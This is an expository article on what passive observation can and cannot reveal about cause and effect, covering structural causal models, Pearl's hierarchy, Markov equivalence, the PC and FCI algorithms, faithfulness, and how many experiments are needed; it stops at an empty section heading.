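# What passive observation can and cannot reveal about cause and effect

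## What does it mean for data to settle a causal question?

Causal inference is the study of what would happen if someone changed something, such as whether patients would live longer on a given drug or whether a shop would lose customers if it raised its prices. Experiments are the standard way to find out, but many would be too expensive, unethical or physically impossible. Researchers then rely on passive observation, which means recording variables without setting any of them. Medical records, censuses and star catalogs are mostly observational data, the kind collected this way. AI systems also learn largely from records, so the limits of observational data affect how much they could learn about the world by reading.

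Causal questions often start from a correlation. In *Chocolate Consumption, Cognitive Function, and Nobel Laureates*, Messerli compared 23 countries in 2012 and found a correlation of 0.791 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation) between chocolate eaten per head and Nobel laureates per head. He noted that chocolate may sharpen minds, that sharp-minded people may seek out chocolate, or that something else may drive both. The paper is partly a joke, but the correlation is real. *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* repeated the comparison and found a correlation of 0.73. Once the analysis adjusted for national income and average temperature, chocolate was no longer a statistically significant predictor of laureates at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). This suggests a common cause such as wealth but doesn't prove it, since two dozen countries are too few to rule out a modest effect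 of chocolate.

Selection can also create a correlation, as Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) point out in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*. A mechanic who sees only cars that will not start will find that those with good batteries tend to have broken starters, although neither part affects the other. If we set selection aside, Messerli's three readings remain, and a small numerical example shows exactly how they differ.

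### Three models behind one correlation

Let X and Y be two variables that together follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.8. Each of the three models below produces exactly this distribution. In these models, U, V and L are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the observer records only X and Y.

| Model | Rules | Average Y where X happens to be 2 | Average Y after setting X to 2 | Average X after setting Y to 2 |
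|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | X = U; Y = 0.8X + 0.6V | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Reverse | Y = V; X = 0.8Y + 0.6U | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Common cause | X = 0.894L + 0.447U; Y = 0.894L + 0.447V | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) gives the forward and reverse models for any correlation. In the forward model, the variance of Y is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the common-cause model, each variable has variance 0.894² + 0.447² = 1, and the part they share is 0.894² = 0.8. Means, variances and correlations fully determine a normal distribution, so the three models match in every statistic computed from X and Y.

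Each row of the table is a structural causal model, which consists of a causal graph and a rule for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. In the graph, arrows run from direct causes to their effects and never form a loop. (Real causes sometimes loop, as when warming melts sea ice and the loss of ice adds to the warming, but loop-free graphs are the usual starting point.) The geneticist Sewall Wright began combining equations with arrows around 1920, and Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains why Wright needed both. The equation Y = 0.8X + 0.6V can be rearranged into X = (Y − 0.6V)/0.8, which looks as if Y were producing X. An arrow from X to Y shows that X is the cause. The graphs X → Y and Y → X nevertheless belong to the same Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences.

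An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, writes setting X to 2 as do(X=2). This intervention replaces the rule for X with X = 2 and leaves every other rule alone. On the graph, it erases the arrows that point into X. In the forward model, the rule for Y still contains 0.8X, and V averages 0, so Y averages 1.6. In the reverse model, the rule for Y is Y = V, so setting X to 2 does not affect Y. In the common-cause model, X no longer depends on L, but Y still follows L, which averages 0.

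If X is merely observed to be 2, however, the best guess for Y is 1.6 whichever model is true. Success at passive prediction therefore gives no evidence about which model is true.

The assumption that an intervention leaves the other rules unchanged can fail. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) mentions treatments that change how patients behave or report their outcomes. The rule that produces Y under treatment then differs from the one that produced it before the intervention.

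L is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Because nobody recorded L, it is also a hidden common cause. In an example from Mooij and colleagues, countries with more breeding pairs of storks have more human births, and the obvious confounder is land area. Analysts can often deal with a confounder by comparing cases where it is similar, for example countries of similar size, but only if they have recorded it.

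Confounding can also occur alongside a real effect. In Pearl's linear version of the problem, the correlation is the sum β + c, where β is the effect of X on Y and c is the contribution of hidden common causes. An observed correlation of 0.8 could be 0.8 + 0, 0 + 0.8, or 0.3 + 0.5. It could even be −0.2 + 1.0, in which case raising X would lower Y even though the two rise together in the data. No statistical test on X and Y alone can separate the two parts. Pearl generalizes this into a rule that every causal conclusion from observational data depends on at least one causal assumption that those data cannot test.

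### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented disease for which the answers differ greatly between levels. A quarter of people are naturally resistant to the disease. Resistance usually comes with high blood pressure, and doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

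- **Seeing:** how likely is a patient who took the drug to survive? The answer is 74%, against 32% for patients who did not take it.
- **Doing:** what share of patients would survive if everyone took the drug? The answer is 25%, against 40% if nobody did.
- **Imagining:** would a patient who went without the drug and died have lived with it? The chance is about 2%.

In the records, survival is more than 40 percentage points higher among patients who took the drug, but giving it to everyone would cut survival by 15 points. The reversal comes from resistance, a confounder that raises both a patient's chance of survival and, through blood pressure, the chance of getting the prescription. About three quarters of the people who took the drug were resistant, compared with one quarter of the population.

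Information from one level generally does not answer questions at a higher one. Pearl's *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives the example of a shop that wants to double a price. Old sales records alone cannot settle what would happen, because customers may choose differently at the new price. Experiments also leave many questions about individual cases open, since nobody can go back and withhold a drug from a patient who has already taken it.

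### Identification and estimation

Data can fail to settle a causal question for two reasons. The sample may be too small, which is a problem of estimation, or the answer may stay open even with an infinite sample, which is a failure of identification. *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022) treats identification as the question to settle before estimation begins.

Under Pearl's definition, a quantity is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy them and generate the same distribution of recorded data also give the same value for the quantity. Suppose the quantity is the average of Y after do(X=2). If we assume only that some structural causal model produced the data, the forward and reverse models both qualify. The forward model gives 1.6 and the reverse model gives 0, so the quantity is not identifiable. If we also assume that Y does not affect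 X and that the two have no hidden common cause, only the forward model qualifies, and the answer is 1.6 even though the data have not changed.

A larger sample makes the estimated slope more precise but doesn't show whether X causes Y. The standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the true slope of 0.8) is about 0.06 with 100 records and about 0.0006 with a million. Even with a million records, an analyst can't tell whether setting X to 2 would move Y by 1.6 or not at all. If the choice is between the forward and reverse models, the safest guess for the change in Y is 0.8, halfway between, which is wrong by 0.8 either way. Emadi proves that no method restricted to such data can guarantee a smaller typical error, whatever the sample size.

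*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) notes that a prediction may be close to the true effect even when the available data and assumptions do not identify that effect. Such a prediction is accurate by luck, and nothing in the data would distinguish it from an inaccurate one.

Even when a causal effect is identifiable, it may be hard to estimate. *What can be estimated?* (2019) criticizes treating "identifiable" as a synonym for "estimable from data", and compares causal problems with ill-posed inverse problems. In these, the exact distribution may determine a quantity uniquely, but a tiny error in the distribution can cause a large error in the answer. Real samples always contain some error, so an identifiable effect can still be impossible to estimate accurately in practice.

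### Why random assignment works

The standard account of experiments uses a different notation, potential outcomes, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomized experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to observational studies in 1974. Take a job-training program. For each person, let Y(1) be the employment outcome with the program and Y(0) the outcome without it. The average causal effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the mean difference over the whole population. Nobody can compute the difference directly for a single person, because each person either takes the program or does not, so only one of the two outcomes happens. In Pearl's notation, the same average effect is E[Y | do(1)] − E[Y | do(0)]. In the running example, the average effect of moving X from 0 to 2 is 1.6 in the forward model and 0 in the others.

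Comparing people who enrolled in a program with people who did not will generally not give the program's average effect. As Wang and colleagues explain, motivated and better-educated people may be more likely to enroll and also more likely to find work without the program. The difference in employment between the two groups then combines the program's effect with the effects of motivation and education.

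If a coin flip decides who enrolls, an arrow from the coin replaces every other arrow into enrollment. Motivation still affects employment, but it no longer affects who is in the program. The same is true of education, family circumstances and any cause that nobody thought to measure. The experimenter therefore does not need a list of confounders, which is the great advantage of randomization over statistical adjustment. Apart from chance differences, people in the program are the same mix as people outside it, so the gap in employment between the groups estimates the program's average effect.

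If an experimenter sets X at random in the running example, the slope of Y on X stays at 0.8 in the forward model and drops to 0 in the reverse and common-cause models. This settles whether X affects Y, but it does not distinguish the reverse model from the common-cause model. Distinguishing those two requires setting Y and observing X, as the last column of the table shows. Sometimes an experiment on a third variable is enough. *CIDER-FM* (2026) constructs two models that no amount of passive observation can distinguish but that a randomized experiment on another variable can.

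Randomization balances groups on average over many repetitions, not in each trial, so small trials can easily end up with unbalanced groups. If 20 trainees, ten of them highly motivated, are split at random into two groups of ten, one group will get seven or more of the motivated trainees about 18% of the time. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* lists chance imbalance among the warnings of the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, along with the point that an average can conceal effects that differ widely from person to person. Larger trials reduce chance imbalance, but their averages can still conceal those differences.

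The invented drug shows how a trial result can be correct for one population and wrong for another. The drug raises survival by 30 points among resistant patients and lowers it by 30 points among everyone else. A perfect trial in the original population would show only the average effect, a loss of 15 points. An equally perfect trial in a population where 80% of people were resistant would show a gain of 18 points.

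Real trials seldom draw their patients at random from the population that doctors want to treat. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* stresses that trials enroll patients as they turn up at the clinic and meet the entry criteria, so applying the result to anyone else requires assuming that the difference between treatments carries over. That assumption is not always safe. *When randomization is not enough* (2026) discusses β-blockers, heart drugs on which randomized trials have reached divergent results. It attributes the divergence to differences in populations and health care systems, which change how much the drugs benefit patients even though their action on the body is stable.

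## How many causal structures fit the same data?

When X and Y are the only variables on record, an analyst cannot distinguish X → Y from Y → X by passive observation. Data on a third variable can sometimes help. Some graphs imply that a correlation disappears among cases with the same value of the third variable, while others imply that one appears, and an analyst can check the data for either pattern. A and C are conditionally independent given B if A does not help to predict C among cases with the same B. Holding B fixed here means comparing cases where B is the same, without intervening on B.

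### Chains, forks and colliders

Suppose one arrow joins A and B, another joins B and C, and none joins A and C. The arrows can then form a chain, a fork or a collider.

In a chain, A → B → C, the middle variable passes the influence on, as when a fire makes smoke and the smoke sets off an alarm. Fires and alarms are correlated, but if the alarm responds only to smoke, then at any given level of smoke it is just as likely to ring without a fire as with one. In a fork, A ← B → C, the middle variable is a common cause, as land area is for storks and births. Among countries of equal size, the correlation between storks and births should vanish. In a collider, A → B ← C, the middle variable is a common effect. The two causes are unrelated overall but correlated among cases where the effect is the same, like the batteries and starters in the mechanic's cars.

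The table gives numbers for normally distributed variables with variance 1. Each arrow has strength 0.8 in the chain and the fork, and 0.6 in the collider.

| Structure | Correlation of A and C | Correlation of A and C with B held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.64 | 0 |
| Fork | 0.64 | 0 |
| Collider | 0 | −0.56 |

No observational data on these three variables can separate the chain from the fork. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) explains why. The chain factors the joint distribution as P(A)P(B|A)P(C|B). By Bayes' rule, P(A)P(B|A) equals P(B)P(A|B), so the same distribution is also P(B)P(A|B)P(C|B), which is the fork. Applying Bayes' rule again, to B and C, gives the reversed chain, A ← B ← C. The collider instead requires P(B|A,C), which does not appear in the other three factorizations.

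A rule called d-separation extends this to graphs of any size. Take any path between two variables, ignoring which way its arrows point, and let S be the set of variables held fixed. S blocks the path if the path has a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or if it has a collider and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in S. Downstream variables matter because they carry information about the collider, just as a mechanic learns something about the car from hearing that its owner took the bus. If S blocks every path between two variables, the graph implies that they are independent given S.

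Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs belong to the same Markov equivalence class exactly when they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. An analyst can therefore check equivalence without comparing all the independences the graphs imply. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow joins them in either direction, and a collider A → B ← C is unshielded if A and C are not adjacent.

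The independences reveal which variables are adjacent, because adjacent variables stay dependent whatever the analyst holds fixed, while two non-adjacent variables are always independent once all their direct causes are held fixed. They also reveal unshielded colliders, because a set of variables that separates A from C can never include their common effect B, but must include B in a chain or fork. If A and C are adjacent, no set separates them, so this test is unavailable.

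### The PC algorithm on four variables

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses the independences in the data to find the class of causal graphs that imply them. It assumes faithfulness (every independence in the data comes from the graph), no loops and no hidden common causes.

Suppose the season affects how often a sprinkler runs and how often it rains, and the sprinkler and the rain both wet the pavement. The season also affects the pavement directly, through dew. The true graph has five arrows: season → sprinkler, season → rain, sprinkler → pavement, rain → pavement and season → pavement. The algorithm receives only a large table of records.

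1. **Find the links.** PC starts with an undirected link between every pair, six in all, and searches for independences, first with nothing held fixed, then with one variable, then with two. Four variables allow 24 possible independence statements (six pairs, each with four possible sets to hold fixed). Here exactly one is true: sprinkler and rain are independent given the season. PC deletes the link between them and notes that the season separated them.
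2. **Find the colliders.** Sprinkler and rain still share two neighbors, season and pavement. The season helped to separate them, so it is not a collider. The pavement did not, so it must be one, which gives sprinkler → pavement ← rain.
3. **Work out what follows.** Some of the remaining links can point only one way without creating a loop or an unshielded collider that step 2 would have found. PC orients those.

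For the third step, Meek (1995), in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge*, gives three rules:

- If A → B, B and C share an undirected link, and A and C are not adjacent, then B → C. The opposite arrow would create a new unshielded collider.
- If A → B → C, and A and C share an undirected link, then A → C. The opposite arrow would close a loop.
- If A has undirected links to B, C and D, and C → B ← D with C and D not adjacent, then A → B.

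The third rule orients the link between season and pavement as season → pavement. Suppose the pavement affected the season. The sprinkler and rain both affect the pavement, so their links with the season would have to point at the season to avoid a loop. The season would then be an unshielded collider, which step 2 ruled out.

One independence has fixed three of the five arrows. The links between season and sprinkler and between season and rain stay undirected. Meek proves that any link his rules leave undirected points one way in some member of the class and the other way in another. This class has three members. In the first, the season affects both sprinkler and rain. In the second, the sprinkler affects the season, which affects rain. In the third, rain affects the season, which affects the sprinkler.

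These graphs imply different effects of interventions. Turning on the sprinkler has no effect on the weather in the first graph but changes the chance of rain in the second. We know that sprinklers don't affect the weather, but that knowledge comes from outside the data. Meek's procedure accepts such knowledge as an input and uses a fourth rule to work out its consequences. Here, forbidding arrows into the season leaves only the true graph. Without outside knowledge, choosing among the three graphs requires an experiment or a further assumption, such as one about the shape of the noise. Similarly, the causal hierarchy theorem shows that, for structural causal models in general, observational data almost never settle every question about interventions.

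### How large the classes are

The 25 loop-free graphs on three variables fall into 11 classes. The graph with no arrows is in a class by itself. Six graphs have one arrow, and they form three classes of two. Twelve graphs have two arrows. There are three ways to place the two links, and each gives a collider, which is alone in its class, and a class of three made up of two chains and a fork. The six graphs with three arrows form a single class.

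Gillispie and Perlman (2001), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted the classes by computer for up to ten variables.

| Variables | Graphs | Classes | Average graphs per class | Largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 25 | 11 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 4 | 543 | 185 | 2.9 | 24 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 8,782 | 3.3 | 120 |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 | 3,628,800 |

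The largest class always consists of the fully connected graphs, which imply no independences. Each ordering of the n variables gives one such graph, so the class contains n! graphs.

On average, the classes look encouragingly small. With ten variables, more than a quarter of them contain a single graph, so independences alone would determine every arrow in that graph. However, these classes hold only about 7% of all the graphs. Schmid and Sly, in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes of random directed acyclic graphs* (2022), prove that the expected size of the class containing a uniformly random graph stays below a fixed constant, however many variables there are.

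But drawing uniformly from all graphs mostly produces very dense ones, in which a typical variable is directly linked to about half of the others. These graphs contain many unshielded colliders. Real causal structures are probably much sparser, and they may include hidden common causes or loops. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) shows that the average class becomes exponentially large in each of these cases. In the bounds below, c is a positive constant that differs from case to case.

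One model of sparse graphs on n variables includes each possible arrow with probability p and discards any graph with a loop. If p is at least 6/n and shrinks faster than 1/log n, then for large n a graph's equivalence class almost always has at least 2^(c(1/p)/log²(1/p)) members, where c is a positive constant. If the average number of neighbors stays constant as variables are added, 1/p grows in proportion to n, so this lower bound grows almost exponentially with n. The proof uses variables whose only direct cause has no causes of its own. Reversing the arrow between such a variable and its cause changes no independence. If k of these arrows share no endpoints, each can point either way regardless of the others, which gives at least 2^k equivalent graphs.

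This bound applies as n grows without limit and is little help for graphs of practical size. With p = 6/n and a million variables, the constant in the proof is too small to guarantee even one reversible arrow. The true classes could be far larger than the bound, and Jahn and colleagues call for simulations to find out. Simulations in *Reversible MCMC on Markov equivalence classes of sparse directed acyclic graphs* (2012) suggest that most sparse classes have few undirected links. But they sample classes rather than graphs, so a class with a million members counts no more than a class with one.

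The result for hidden common causes is stronger. In a random graph where any pair of variables may also have a hidden common cause, the expected class size is at least 2^(cn²). Suppose that A → B → C and that B and C also have a hidden common cause. Adding an arrow A → C then doesn't change any of the independences, so the data leave open whether the arrow exists at all, not just which way it points. Jahn and colleagues show that a random graph contains a huge number of these optional arrows.

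For random graphs that may contain loops, the bound is 2^(cn). Reversing a loop of three or more variables preserves every independence if the head of each arrow entering the loop also moves back one variable in the loop's original order. A graph with k separate loops therefore has at least 2^k equivalent graphs.

### What hidden variables leave open

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) extends PC to allow for hidden common causes. Since an analyst can always add more hidden variables without worsening the fit, infinitely many graphs match any dataset. FCI summarizes what they share in a partial ancestral graph, which has an arrowhead, a tail or a circle at each end of every link. On a link between A and B, an arrowhead at B means B does not cause A, even indirectly. A tail at B means B does cause A, and a circle at B means the data don't determine whether it does. Arrowheads at both ends mean neither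 causes the other, so a hidden common cause must link them.

In the pavement example, FCI finds the same five links and puts an arrowhead at the pavement end of three of them. Wet pavement therefore doesn't cause rain, sprinkler use, or the season. Every other end gets a circle, so FCI can't determine whether rain wets the pavement, because a hidden common cause might account for that link.

Sometimes a causal arrow can be identified even when hidden causes are possible. Suppose the sprinkler runs on a random timer, so it is independent of both season and rain, and wet pavement is slippery. Sprinkler use and slipperiness are correlated, but become independent once wetness is held fixed. A hidden common cause of wetness and slipperiness could not produce this pattern on its own. Wetness would be a collider between the sprinkler and the hidden cause, so sprinkler use and slipperiness would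 be independent overall and correlated once wetness was held fixed. If wetness also affected slipperiness, holding wetness fixed would still create a correlation through the hidden cause. Given faithfulness, wet pavement must therefore cause slipperiness. Verma and Pearl call such a variable a genuine cause.

Structures with hidden variables can also restrict the data in ways that no independence test detects. Suppose a lottery decides who is invited to a job-training program, and unrecorded motivation affects both who joins and who finds work. The graph implies no independence among invitation, program and employment, whether the invitation affects employment only through the program or also directly, say by impressing employers.

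Suppose that 70% of invited people join the program and find work, while 70% of uninvited people join but do not find work. Because a lottery decided who was invited, both percentages apply to the whole population, so at least 40% of people must belong to both groups. These people would join either way but find work only if invited. The invitation must therefore affect employment by some route other than the program, so the first graph is wrong. The general form of this restriction is an inequality on probabilities. Some structures also imply equalities that appear only after reweighting the data.

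*The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables* (Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2025) measures how much these extra restrictions matter. The paper assumes the order of the recorded variables is known, and groups together structures that can produce exactly the same distributions. With three recorded variables there are 15 groups, and independences single out ten of them. With four, independences single out fewer than 10% of the groups, while at least 85% imply some inequality. An algorithm that tests only for independence therefore misses many distinctions that the data could support in principle. These distinctions are hard to use in practice because nobody has an easy way to derive all the inequalities for a given structure.

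### When effects cancel

PC and FCI both delete the link between two variables when they find that the variables are independent. This is a mistake if the variables affect each other but the effects cancel out. Faithfulness is the assumption that such cancellation doesn't occur.

Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, give an example with cigarettes smoked (X), later disease (Y) and an unrecorded common cause (Z), all with variance 1:

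X = 0.9Z + noise

Y = 0.72X − 0.8Z + noise

Smoking has a strong effect on disease (0.72), but the common cause contributes 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72 to their correlation, so the total correlation is exactly zero. An analyst who assumes faithfulness would conclude that smoking does not cause disease.

The usual defense of the faithfulness assumption is that exact cancellation would have probability zero if the strengths of the arrows were drawn at random from a continuous range. Earlier proofs of this covered only particular families of models. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, prove a related result for essentially any kind of variable. They show that an arbitrarily small change can make an unfaithful distribution faithful, and that a faithful distribution stays faithful under any small enough change.

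In some systems, however, effects cancel by design. Boeken and colleagues mention a thermostat that turns up the heating when someone opens a window. The room stays at the same temperature, so in the records opening windows seems to have no effect. Khamseh points out in the lecture course *Methods for Causal Inference* that living things regulate themselves in much the same way. The parameters of evolved and engineered systems are not random, so the argument that exact cancellation has probability zero is weakest for bodies, machines and perhaps economies with active central banks.

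Near-cancellation is a problem even if exact cancellation never happens. If the effect of smoking were 0.73 instead of 0.72, the distribution would be faithful, with a correlation of 0.01. But with 10,000 records the standard error is also about 0.01, so a test at the usual 5% level would miss the correlation about 83% of the time. A test on a million records would detect it, but would probably miss the correlation of 0.001 that an effect of 0.721 produces.

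Robins and colleagues prove that when common causes may be hidden, no single sample size makes a false conclusion unlikely for every faithful distribution. Some sample size is large enough for any one faithful distribution, but the analyst doesn't know which distribution produced the data, and so can't tell how large a sample is needed. Randomly assigning X removes this problem.

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, tested how often near-cancellations occur. They generated random graphs with ten variables and about two neighbors per variable, and drew the strength of each arrow uniformly between −1 and 1. They checked whether any correlation that should be nonzero, with or without other variables held fixed, fell below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, nearly all the graphs had at least one such correlation. At 0.01 about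 90% did, and at 0.001 about 70%. The standard error with a million records is about 0.001, so most of these small, sparse graphs would contain a dependence that might go undetected even with a million records.

These figures somewhat overstate the danger. Many of the near-zero correlations come from weak arrows, which can often be missed without much harm. When Uhler and colleagues excluded weak arrows, the problem shrank for sparse graphs but hardly changed for dense ones, where many paths can offset one another. PC also skips many of the tests they counted, but counting only the relevant ones reduced the failure rate only slightly.

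This helps explain why PC can perform worse than theorems about it suggest. In *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008) prove that PC recovers the right class for large sparse graphs, even if the number of variables grows much faster than the number of records. But their proof requires every real dependence to exceed a minimum size, a condition that so many of the random graphs fail. The resulting errors are sometimes visible in the output. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann note in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2008) that on real samples PC may find colliders that contradict each other, or return a pattern that no loop-free graph fits. More often, a missed dependence produces a plausible graph that is wrong.

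One remedy is to let the algorithm leave some questions unanswered. Spirtes and Zhang, in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects* (2014), replace the requirement that every dependence have a minimum size with a weaker condition on groups of three mutually adjacent variables. Under that condition, a large enough sample guarantees small errors for some features of the graph, but their method sometimes declares a question undecidable where PC would have answered it.

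## Can more data or more computing power close the gap?

Suppose two causal models give every possible set of records the same probability, and an analyst initially thinks the first model is three times as likely as the second. Under Bayes' rule, the analyst updates these odds by multiplying them by the probability of the observed records under the first model divided by their probability under the second. Because the two probabilities are equal, this ratio is always 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 1 no matter how many records the analyst collects.

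A large sample can distinguish two models that assign even slightly different probabilities to the data. If a coin is fair under one model and lands heads 51% of the time under the other, 100,000 flips will usually shift the odds between them by a factor of more than a million. The forward and reverse models of X and Y assign the same probability to every sample, so more data never favors one over the other. Unlimited computing power could not separate models that imply the same distribution either, though it could help derive everything that a causal graph implies about the data, including the inequalities that are hard to work out when some variables are hidden.

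Real analyses compare many models, and observational data can rule out most of them. The remaining models all imply the true distribution, so the data don't change their odds relative to one another. An analyst may favor one of them because it is simpler, but that preference is part of the prior odds.

### What the causal hierarchy theorem proves

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for every structural causal model with at least two recorded variables, there is another model that fits the same observational data but predicts different results from interventions. If some recorded variable affects another in the original model, none does in the second model, and a single hidden common cause produces all the correlations. If no recorded variable affects another in the original model, the second model includes an effect that can't be detected in the data.

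In one of their examples of such an effect, there are four equally common types of patient:

| Type | Takes the treatment | Recovers in the records | Would recover if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated. The records would look the same if the treatment did nothing and recovery were a coin flip. In that case, treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 50%. In the case described in the table, treating everyone would raise it to 75%, because type B patients would benefit from the treatment but never take it. Assuming faithfulness would rule out the case in the table, but we can't tell from these records whether that assumption holds.

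The full causal hierarchy theorem also covers the step from experiments to counterfactuals. It shows that, for almost every model, data from one level leave some questions at the next level open. The exceptions have measure zero, meaning that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability zero of being one. They all occur at the step from experiments to counterfactuals, so observational data alone always leave some questions about interventions open.

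A set of measure zero can still include cases that are common in practice. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being a fraction, yet fractions are the numbers people use most. Fully deterministic models are among the exceptions to the theorem, and engineers try to build machines that are nearly deterministic. The theorem concerns inference without causal assumptions, so it doesn't rule out causal inference from observational data when such assumptions are available. Bareinboim and colleagues spend much of their paper on cases where a known graph makes an effect identifiable.

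Which sets count as negligible depends on the choice of measure. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) avoid that choice by asking which hypotheses statistical tests could verify. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some sequence of tests keeps the rate of false acceptance below a fixed limit and, when the hypothesis is true, accepts it with probability approaching one as data accumulate. For example, tests can verify that two variables are dependent but not that they are exactly independent, because a dependence too small to detect always remains possible.

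Ibeling and Icard prove that the models in which experiments settle every counterfactual form a "meager" set, which is too small to contain any verifiable hypothesis. Even unlimited data from every possible experiment could not confirm that a system belongs to it. Their result also depends on a choice, but of a topology (a definition of which models count as close to each other) instead of a measure. That choice is hard to dismiss as arbitrary because the topology matches what tests can tell apart. They agree that there is no model in which observations alone settle the effects of every intervention.

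### How large the gap is in bits

The theorem shows that a gap exists but not how much information is missing. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures the gap as the length of the shortest computer program that could list the effects of setting each variable, given the exact observational distribution.

Emadi's main construction works like a control panel with a master switch, ten relays and ten lamps. The switch is on half the time, at random, and every relay copies it. A lamp lights when the switch is on and every relay wired to that lamp is also on. The records therefore show all 21 variables on together or off together, whatever the wiring. Each of the 10 × 10 = 100 possible wires from relays to lamps may be present or absent, so about 10³⁰ different wirings produce identical records.

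With m relays and m lamps, there are m² possible wires and 2^(m²) wirings. One short sentence describes the observational distribution completely, but for most wirings, describing the intervention effects takes about m² bits, one for each possible wire. If someone chose the wiring at random, no method that uses only passive observation could recover all the effects with probability above 2^(−m²), the success rate of a blind guess, no matter how many records it had.

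Answering a single question is no easier. If someone forces one relay off, a given lamp will certainly be dark if a wire connects it to that relay, and will be dark half the time if not. The safest guess for the probability is 3/4, which is off by 1/4 in either case. The gap stays the same size even if each predicted distribution is allowed to be off by any fixed amount below 1/4.

Experiments can determine the wiring in m settings, one per relay, because forcing a relay off darkens the lamps connected to it and leaves the others following the switch. Emadi proves that no strategy can guarantee success with fewer, because each setting reveals at most one bit per lamp and the wiring contains m² bits. On the panel with ten relays, an engineer who held the switch on and cut one relay at a time would learn the wiring in ten trials, while even an infinite archive of records would not determine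 it.

Emadi designed the panel as a worst case, and it shows little about typical systems. Real relays sometimes fail. If each relay failed independently once in a million records, an analyst who knew that relays control lamps could infer the wiring from the failures. More data would then help, although a given relay would fail with the switch on only about once in two million records.

Emadi also calculates what various assumptions would achieve. In this table, "full variation" means that every combination of values occurs at least occasionally.

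| Assumptions | Gap in Emadi's hardest examples | With about 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden common causes | About n²/4 bits | 2,500 bits |
| No hidden common causes, full variation, faithfulness | About log₂(n!) bits | 525 bits |
| Known graph and full variation, but hidden common causes | About n/2 bits | 50 bits |
| Known graph, full variation, no hidden common causes | A constant | Does not grow |

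The 525 bits are for the largest Markov equivalence class on 100 variables. A class of four graphs leaves only about two bits. (Emadi finds gaps of up to order n² between experiments and counterfactuals too.)

Knowing the causal graph is not enough if the data lack some combinations of values. Even an engineer with the panel's wiring diagram couldn't learn from the records how a lamp behaves when its relay is off and the switch is on, because that combination never occurs.

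### How few experiments can be enough

Ten trials for a hundred unknown wires is efficient, and under stronger assumptions experiments can be even more efficient. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) showed that N − 1 experiments are enough to find every arrow among N variables if each experiment randomizes one variable. If an experiment can randomize any number of variables independently at the same time, log₂(N) + 1 are enough, counting a round of passive observation as one of them.

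Randomizing V and recording W shows whether V directly affects W. If it doesn't, either W directly affects V or neither directly affects the other, so each pair needs a second test, which can be passive observation or an experiment that randomizes W but not V. Fewer experiments are needed if each one tests many pairs at once. For example, eight variables can be numbered from 0 to 7 in binary, from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so every pair has an experiment that randomizes only one of its two variables. Passive observation provides the second test for all pairs. This takes four rounds in total, compared with seven when randomizing one variable at a time.

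The advantage of randomizing several variables at once grows with the number of variables. For 1,024 variables, 11 rounds are enough if experimenters can randomize half of them at once, 191 if they can randomize at most 16 at a time, and 1,023 if they can randomize only one at a time.

These counts assume faithfulness, no hidden common causes, no selection, no feedback loops, and samples large enough to reveal every independence. They are for the worst case, a fully connected graph, so prior knowledge can reduce them. But few laboratories could randomize 512 variables independently. The nearest example in the paper is biologists suppressing several genes at once. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N single-variable experiments or 2log₂(N) larger ones would be enough even if there may be hidden common causes.

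Emadi's panel is consistent with the formula, even though its 21 variables require ten settings and the formula gives about five. A setting holds each chosen variable at one value, whereas a randomized experiment runs through many combinations of values. Given enough trials, randomizing all ten relays together would reveal the panel's whole wiring in one experiment.

### Does recording more variables help?

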